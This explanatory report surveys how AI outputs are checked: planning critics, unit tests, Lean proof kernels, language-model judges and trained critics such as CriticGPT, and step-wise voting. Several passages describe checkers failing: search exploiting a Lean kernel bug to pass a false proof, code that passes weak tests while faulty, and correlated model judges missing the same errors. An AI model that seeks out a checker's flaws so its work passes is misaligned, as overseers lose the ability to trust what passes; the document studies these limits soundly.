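A sound checker makes an unreliable model usable because every answer it accepts is correct, though some questions get no answer. Checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers help much less, especially on hard problems. No checker can verify that its test matches what the user wanted.

### A model surrounded by critics

Kambhampati's group, which had measured GPT-4's failures at planning and self-critique, also proposed a way to use such models anyway. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop in which a language model proposes plans and other programs judge them:

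1. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. If the critics need a special format, a model rewrites the plan in that format.
3. A set of critics tests the plan, each for one kind of requirement. For a trip, one might add up the costs while another looks up every flight.
4. A controller combines the critics' objections into one message and sends it to the model, which proposes a new plan.
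5. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or the allowed number of rounds runs out. In the second case, the system returns nothing.

Hard critics test whether a plan is correct, for example whether every action is legal. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and they can be language models, since a mistake about style doesn't make a plan unworkable. Only the hard critics guarantee that every returned plan is correct.

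The loop isn't guaranteed to find a plan, because that depends on what the model proposes. In the group's early tests, which used VAL as the critic and allowed up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 70% of problems in Logistics but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

### Travel plans

The group then tried the loop on travel planning. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with a $1,400 budget, and the prompt lists the available flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan has to meet the traveller's explicit demands and some common-sense ones, such as not eating at the same restaurant every day. In one case, the critics flagged a room that required a longer stay and a breakfast that wasn't in the data.

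*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested the models on 180 requests, with up to ten rounds each. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 2.8% with only the common-sense critics and 1.6% with only the critics for explicit demands.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, added three scheduling tasks. The table gives the success rate with a single answer, then with up to ten rounds.

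| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan with flights, hotels and meals | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Route through 3 to 10 cities | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meetings with up to 10 friends | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Finding a free time in several calendars | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

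Every score rose, but the comparison is between one attempt and up to ten, so extra attempts would have produced some of the gain even without criticism. The critics were also the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so the loop could stop as soon as it had a passing score. This is less of a problem than in the early self-correction studies, where the stopping rule used the correct answer. Here the critics mostly test requirements stated in the request or the data, and a travel company could write the same tests.

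In further experiments with GPT-4o mini on the calendar task, telling the model what was wrong with its schedule worked better than just rejecting it, but naming only the first fault worked about as well as listing them all. Asking for several schedules in each round helped much more, raising the success rate after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%.

A plan that passes the critics is guaranteed to meet only the requirements they test, although Gundawar and colleagues describe every plan their system returns as guaranteed to be correct. In the task about meeting friends, the aim is to meet as many as possible. The critic they describe checks only whether each planned meeting can take place, so a schedule with a single meeting could pass.

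Writing critics takes work, though a model can do part of it. GPT-4-Turbo wrote code for several of the travel critics, and after small fixes that code worked as well as the original. However, the researchers had the original critics to compare it with, which someone starting on a new task wouldn't have.

### Leaving the search to a planner

*LLM+P* (2023) gives the language model less to do. The model translates an ordinary request into a formal planning problem, and a classical planning program solves it. The resulting plan is valid for the problem as the model wrote it down. But if the model leaves out the fact that a truck holds only two packages, the planner may return a plan that overloads the truck. The plan checker VAL will accept that plan because it relies on the same faulty description.

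Kambhampati and colleagues object that this reduces language models to "glorified translators". It also limits users to problems that the planner's formal language can express and the planner can solve in a reasonable time. But they accept that when a planner can solve a problem, using it may be orders of magnitude more efficient than using their own loop.

A model can also help with the planner's search. Planners often decide which state to explore next by using a heuristic, a formula or short program that estimates how far a state is from the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa and colleagues had language models write heuristics in Python.

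An error in a heuristic does less harm than an error in a plan. In the earlier Blocksworld problem, a heuristic that counts unmet goal conditions would favour the tempting first move of putting B on C. A greedy agent would commit to that move, but a planner keeps the alternatives and can return to them. The planner also applies the rules itself, so a bad heuristic can waste time or lead to a longer plan but can't make the planner accept an illegal action.

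The model writes the heuristics before the search begins, so the planner doesn't have to call it again at every step. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) reports that a planner using such heuristics matched leading programs on many problems involving numerical quantities.

### How much a checker's errors matter

Few real tasks have a sound verifier. To see what an imperfect one does, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right. The checker accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 270, and 20% of the 700 wrong ones, which is 140. Of the 410 accepted answers, 270 are right, or about 66%. In general:

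share of accepted answers that are right = *a* × *t* / (*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Here *a* is the share of all answers that are right, *t* is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *f* is the false acceptance rate. The verifier gain is this result minus *a*, which in the example is 66 − 30 = 36 percentage points.

Retrying until the checker accepts an answer doesn't raise the 66%. Each new answer has the same chances as the last, so the first accepted answer is right 66% of the time, however many attempts it took. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the checker will accept something. After ten attempts, it will have accepted an answer for 99.5% of questions, and about a third of those answers will be wrong.

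Lowering the false acceptance rate from 20% to 2% changes the result far more. The checker then accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 140, so 270 of the 284 accepted answers, or about 95%, are right. False rejections matter less here. If this stricter checker accepted only 45% of the right answers, about 91% of all accepted answers would still be right, though the model would need more attempts.

The difficulty of the question also has a large effect. The table keeps the share of right answers that the checker accepts at 90%.

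| Right answers before checking | Right among accepted, 20% false acceptance | Right among accepted, 2% false acceptance | Right among accepted, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 33% | 83% | 100% |
| 1% | 4% | 31% | 100% |

A checker that looks excellent on moderately hard questions can therefore be nearly useless on very hard ones. Real sets of questions contain both, so it is risky to keep retrying until an answer passes. The model soon gets the easier questions right, and those still open after many attempts are mostly ones it rarely solves. An answer to one of these that finally passes is probably wrong.

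### Unit tests that miss bugs

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this matters when a model keeps trying until its program passes. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP (another set of short programming problems) as the checker, then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of tests to see which really worked.

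In one problem, the task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, as the formula predicts for models that start with fewer right answers. Some models' accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so those models could not have caught up with GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

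Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by hidden bugs. If a working program earns 1 point, a faulty one that passes the tests loses 4, and giving up scores 0, then using an accepted program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of working. With this penalty, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. But for some models, errors increased only slowly with more attempts, and a higher limit was best when the penalty for bugs was small.

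The models and problems in this study are from 2024 or earlier, so its figures don't describe current coding agents. Much of the effect also came from a subset of problems with poor tests, and better tests would raise the limit. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the model. As models take on harder programs, a larger share of the code that passes tests with the same gaps will be faulty, unless the models are as accurate on those programs as on easier ones.

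### Good feedback that models don't use

A checker can point out what is wrong with an answer as well as accept or reject it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how well models use such feedback when it is nearly ideal. GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer, the full solution where one existed, and all of the solver's earlier attempts. It explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking), and each had up to ten rounds.

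Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared it with the accuracy a model would reach if it used all of the good feedback. Even the best models remained 15% to 25% below that ceiling on AIME 2024 and 3% to 8% below it on the science questions of GPQA. The AIME figure is rough because the exam has only 30 problems.

Detailed feedback still helped. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME with it, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

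Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors Claude still made after ten rounds. In 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test, the feedback was clear and correct but Claude didn't successfully use it. The researchers call this resistance, but the category probably also includes cases where the model tried to follow the advice and couldn't. No model scored above 20% on a multiplication task with unfamiliar arithmetic rules, where the next calculation can still be hard even if the model is told where the last one went wrong.

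They found no sign that the cause was overconfidence, familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

On multiple-choice questions, models often repeated the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. Accuracy improved when the surrounding program sampled 25 answers and discarded any the model had already tried, but it stayed below the ceiling.

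A similar measure helped the travel planner. If a hotel required a seven-night stay and the trip lasted five, the program deleted that hotel from the prompt instead of relying on the model to avoid it. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed. So part of the remedy is for the program to enforce corrections where it can, rather than only describe them to the model.

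### The longest proof in mathematics

Proof checkers come closest to ideal verifiers. Many mathematicians now use one called Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Lean passes every finished proof to a small trusted program, the kernel. The check is sound regardless of which tools helped write the proof, so a language model can produce a proof by any method, including guessing.

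In October 2026, the company Axiom Math used Lean to check the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The theorem lists them all: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

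According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the project produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The code contains 2.05 million declarations (named definitions and results), according to the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. If the agents had got 99.99% of these right and nothing had checked them, about 205 would have been wrong, and any of those could have undermined the proof. Because Lean's kernel checked each proof, an agent could fail at a step repeatedly without passing a faulty proof on to the next step.

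The work also exposed errors that human readers had missed. Most were minor, such as misprints, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong, and that Axiom's version proves it a different way.

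Nine days later, the company released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that the Lean version is about 16 million lines long. Only a few years ago, translating mathematics into Lean took so much work that proof checkers couldn't be used on most of it, but that obstacle is shrinking quickly.

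### Can the proof checker be wrong?

Lean's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof although it was invalid. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

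The false proof had also passed an older version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug. If two checkers each accepted 2% of wrong proofs independently, both would accept only 0.04%. That calculation doesn't hold when someone builds a proof to exploit flaws in both. Unit tests and travel critics carry the same risk, since a system that searches long enough for something that passes may find the checker's mistakes instead of a right answer.

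Lean's developers responded by making it easy to recheck a proof with several kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking algorithm. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The software that compiles and runs the kernel could still have bugs, so there is also a version in another programming language.

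When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people rushed to check it with con-leche. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. The kernel therefore poses little remaining risk, and errors in what people ask it to check are a bigger concern.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

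A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses the theorem people had in mind. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. A straightforward way to write it in Lean uses the natural numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, which makes the formal statement false because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

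People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that *a* is less than 0, no natural number would meet it, and Lean would accept a trivial proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

Even reading the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is a large job. The file that contains it depends on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which hold the essential definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The best evidence that they were right was that Axiom had proved the theorem. This is good evidence that no simple group was left out, since an incomplete list would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that no definition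 is too broad, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

Sometimes the formal statement covers only part of the claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

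Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until he had compiled it on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the build must include the file with the main theorem, and that the proof may use only Lean's standard axioms, since an author could otherwise assume the hard part as an extra axiom.

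### Requirements that nobody has formalised

A program can check only requirements that someone has stated precisely enough for it to test. The travel critics, for example, can add up the cost of a trip but can't check whether the traveller will find it restful.

Language models can help write down more of these requirements, but any mistakes they make become part of the checker. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to formalise mathematics but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Later proofs build on earlier definitions, so a poor definition becomes harder to replace as more work depends on it.

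For most open-ended tasks, no program can decide whether the work is good, so the checker has to be a person or another language model.

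## Can another language model serve as the checker?

A second language model can catch many of the first one's mistakes, but it tends to miss those it would have made itself. A checker from a different model family usually helps more than self-checking, though adding more checkers soon stops helping. Training a model to find faults can also work well, provided the training keeps it from inventing faults.

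### Three ways to pair a solver with a checker

The broadest comparison comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku and Boolean satisfiability to mathematics, science questions and everyday knowledge. For the 21 models with training beyond pretraining, it compared three arrangements: a model checking its own answers, those of other models in its family (Llama 3 70B checking Llama 3 8B, for example), or those of models from other families.

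The checker received the problem and the answer in a separate prompt, which described the answer as a student's. It reasoned step by step and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". Lu and colleagues measured the benefit as verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers the checker accepted. They also had 12 of the models retry until a checker accepted an answer, up to ten times, and verifier gain predicted the improvement from retrying well.

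Checking answers from another model family brought the largest gains, and self-checking brought the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest in the study, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

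Lu and colleagues suggest that these reasoning models had already done most of the useful checking while solving the problems. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The solver's accuracy may also explain part of the result. A checker can add at most 20 points to a model that is right 80% of the time, but up to 60 points to one that is right 40% of the time. A strong model checking other families often judges weaker solvers, so it has more errors to catch. But similarity also seems to matter, because across 108 pairs of models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

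The gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

The study tested models with at most 72 billion parameters and capped answers at 8,192 tokens, so its results may not hold for the leading models of 2026. The DeepSeek and Qwen families were also not fully separate, because the DeepSeek models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning.

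### What two models miss together

A second model is most useful as a checker when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models judge 1,000 false claims, and a program accepts a claim only if both models do. The first model wrongly accepts 100 of the claims and the second accepts 50, or 5%. If their errors are independent, the second model accepts 5% of the first model's 100, so the program accepts only five false claims. If the first model also accepts all 50 that the second accepts, the program accepts 50, as many as it would with the second model alone.

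Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false acceptance rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the models' errors. In the example, about 25 false claims get through when the correlation is 0.3, five times as many as when the errors are independent.

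Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected if they picked randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

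Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the overlap between accurate models, since two models that gave the same right answer would both be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever it matched the judge's. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

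### Panels of models

Shared errors also limit larger groups of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so voting would help someone who didn't know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore too strong. They also infer that the group "knows" the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But each question had four options, so 15 independent random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is thus no evidence that a better way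 of combining the answers could recover most of the lost accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

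effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

With *k* = 9 judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. The best judge differed between datasets, so a panel can still protect against choosing a poor judge, even if it doesn't beat the best one.

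Judges from autumn 2026 show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a cheaper system that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. All four scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

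Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results. The main benefit was lower cost. The researchers treated human ratings as the correct answers, and most judges scored more harshly than people did, so some shared errors may reflect a different interpretation of the scale.

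### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All of these studies needed correct answers to count shared errors, but people who use a model as a checker usually don't have them. Gorbett and colleagues propose pairing each claim with its opposite as a partial solution. One pair is "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is true.

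This method misses every case in which both models accept the false claim in a pair and reject the true one. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and also accept the true one in six of those, the method finds six shared errors and misses four. On three of the datasets tested, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the method could establish only 2% to 11%. It finds even fewer shared errors when the models rarely contradict themselves.

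Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activations to find shared errors among the claims both models accepted. Its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on and 0.64 on new datasets, and in some cases it did worse than chance. Activations from one model worked as well as those from both, so the detector seemed to pick up signs that a model was wrong rather than that two models were wrong together.

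Their results on model families look less favourable than those of Lu and colleagues. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Lu and colleagues had models reason about answers that other models had written, whereas Gorbett and colleagues, in their family comparison, turned reasoning off and read verdicts on fixed claims from the models' activations. No model had written those claims, so the results could not reflect a bias towards accepting solutions like the checker's own. A checker from a different family may therefore help mainly by removing that bias, without adding much knowledge that the first model lacks.

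### One model checking its own Olympiad proofs

Self-checking can still work very well in some settings. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the same model to write proofs and to check them in separate calls:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching a final answer.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
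3. With a new prompt, the model acts as an exam grader. It goes through every step and lists critical errors and gaps in the argument, without trying to fix them.
4. In an optional step, it reviews the list and removes mistaken objections.
5. It revises the solution using the list, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and rejects it if serious faults remain after repeated revision.

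Huang and Yang's system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had tested the same models with a simpler method, in which each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose its best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok 4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena later ran Huang and Yang's system on a university competition, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

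Repeating the check is meant to prevent false acceptances. If a single check missed a fatal error 20% of the time and the checks were independent, all five would miss it only 0.03% of the time. Checks by the same model are probably not independent, so the real figure would be higher. But repetition increases false rejections. If each check wrongly objected to 10% of correct proofs, 41% of them would fail at least one of the five. Reviewing objections and allowing revisions help offset this.

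Checking can't account for the whole gain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt, and the second step gave it more tokens to finish the problem. Huang and Yang also ran the program an unspecified number of times, and the comparison with MathArena's method didn't equalise computation. They didn't measure the checker's error rates, but observed that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes objected to trivial gaps.

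DeepSeekMath-V2, which was specially trained to judge proofs, also solved five of the six problems. So special training wasn't necessary to reach that score, though it may have made the checks more reliable. Proofs suit a model that checks its own work, since it can test each step against the ones before it.

### Critics trained on planted bugs

A model can also learn to criticise other models' work. OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early example based on GPT-4, commented on code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the edited code, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would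 rank highly.

Planting the bugs made the critiques easier to judge because the contractors knew at least one real fault that a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

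But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. To control this tradeoff, the researchers generated 28 critiques for each piece of code and chose one using a predicted quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each comment. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

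In a test on other ChatGPT training data, CriticGPT reported problems in some answers that a human had already rated flawless. When people reviewed those answers with its critique, in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had therefore found real faults that people had missed, but about three quarters of the answers it flagged didn't get a much lower rating.

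### Newer critics and the cost of false alarms

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code in isolation. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later code reviewer that OpenAI built because AI systems were writing more code than people could thoroughly review. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer checked every proposed code change inside OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer worked much better with access to the whole codebase than when it saw only the changed lines.

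ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's work, reports that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs. The 52.7% figure shows that developers found many comments useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model, so they may share some blind spots.

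False alarms matter even more when a model acts on them automatically. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested warnings that interrupted Llama 3.1 8B in the middle of a solution. A warning after an error helped the model recover, but one after a correct step could make it abandon sound work. For the warnings to improve overall accuracy, at least 56.0% or 58.9% of them had to be right, depending on the prompt.

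Some critics raise too few alarms. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models could find faulty assumptions in users' requests for recommendations. The models objected to only 0.55% of sound requests but noticed 49.5% of the faulty ones, so making them more reluctant to object would have been a mistake.

Training a critic can lead to more successful repairs and fewer spoiled answers. *LEDGE* (2026) tested critics that examined generated images and produced instructions for an editing program to fix them. A critic based on the Molmo model led to 301 repairs before training. After training on verdicts about which images were wrong, it led to 345 repairs and spoiled only 12 images that had been right, a fifth as many as before. It achieved 65% of the gain possible with ideal criticism, while a Qwen-based critic with the same training achieved 78%. Because the experiment involved images, it is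 only indirect evidence about critics of text and code.

Researchers have also trained small critics for narrower jobs. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter critic that learned to spot answers that misquote a table. It learned first by imitating a stronger model, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

A useful critic also has to suggest something the other model can do. In one case from *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), an untrained critic told a coding agent to run a test that the agent hadn't set up, and the agent gave up correcting itself and submitted a corrupted file. In a similar case, a trained critic noticed that the agent kept repeating an unsuitable editing command and told it to rewrite the file another way. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later. These cases illustrate the difference, but they involved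 different bugs, so they can't show how large it is.

### Does debate improve answers?

In a debate, several models or copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues popularised the method in 2023 and reported that it improved both reasoning and factual accuracy. But a debate uses many more model calls than a single answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that majority voting did better than debate on GSM8K when both used the same number of GPT-3.5 answers.

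Correlated errors help explain why. If most of the models start with the same mistake, the discussion can spread it to the others. But that comparison used an old model and grade-school mathematics, so it doesn't show what debate could do for current models on harder problems.

The case for debate is stronger when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. McAleese and colleagues cite studies in which debates between models helped judges answer questions about stories they hadn't read. The debaters could point the judge to relevant evidence. This differs from having several equally informed models try to improve one another's answers.

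### Choosing a checker

A fresh context can reduce a model's leniency towards its own work, but it isn't always enough. Lu and colleagues ran their self-checks in separate prompts, and the checks still gained little. A fresh context seems most useful when the model can recognise the error once it looks at the work properly, as with a failed code patch or a gap in a proof.

A checker from a different model family is worth trying when the first model already checks its work thoroughly while solving a problem. But the checker's accuracy matters more than which company developed it. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, while changing family altered the average by at most about one percentage point. A weak model from another company could therefore be a worse checker than a strong one from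 the same company.

Special training makes most sense when a model has the relevant knowledge but raises too many false alarms, misses a known type of fault or gives advice that the other model can't use. This training requires examples with known faults, which is why planted bugs were so useful for CriticGPT.

The best way to choose a checker for a particular task is to test the candidates on a sample of answers that people have already marked as right or wrong. Running each candidate once on that sample gives its verifier gain. Agreement among models can't replace the sample, because Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9% of the cases where they all gave the same verdict.

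## Does cutting a task into small steps help?

Cutting a task into small steps can make an imperfect model extremely reliable, because a program can ask for each step several times and correct a mistake before the next step builds on it. This only works if the model's most common answer is right at every step, since one step that it usually gets wrong is enough to make the whole task fail.

### A million moves without a mistake

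The best-known success is MAKER, a system from Cognizant's AI lab. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

MAKER makes separate calls to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes on to the next call. The prompt doesn't include any earlier moves or the reasoning behind past moves.

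For each move, the program collects several replies, counts each one as a vote, and accepts the first answer to get *k* votes ahead of every other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

Before counting votes, the program discards replies that exceed 750 tokens or have the wrong format, treating both as signs of confusion. In one long reply, the model missed that disk 1 was on top of disk 2. It found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and kept repeating its reasoning until it reached its output limit. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

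The format check also rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it caught some wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones.

### Why a small lead is enough

Let *p* be the step accuracy, and assume the worst case for voting, in which all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. The chance that the program accepts the right answer is then:

chance of a right decision = *p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

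At 99% accuracy, a right vote is 99 times as likely as a wrong one. For any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by three, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by three, which is 99³ = 970,299 times less likely. The program therefore makes a wrong decision about once in 970,300 moves. Over the whole puzzle, that averages about 1.08 wrong decisions, with a 34% chance of none. If the program requires a lead of four, it makes a wrong decision only once in about 96 million moves.

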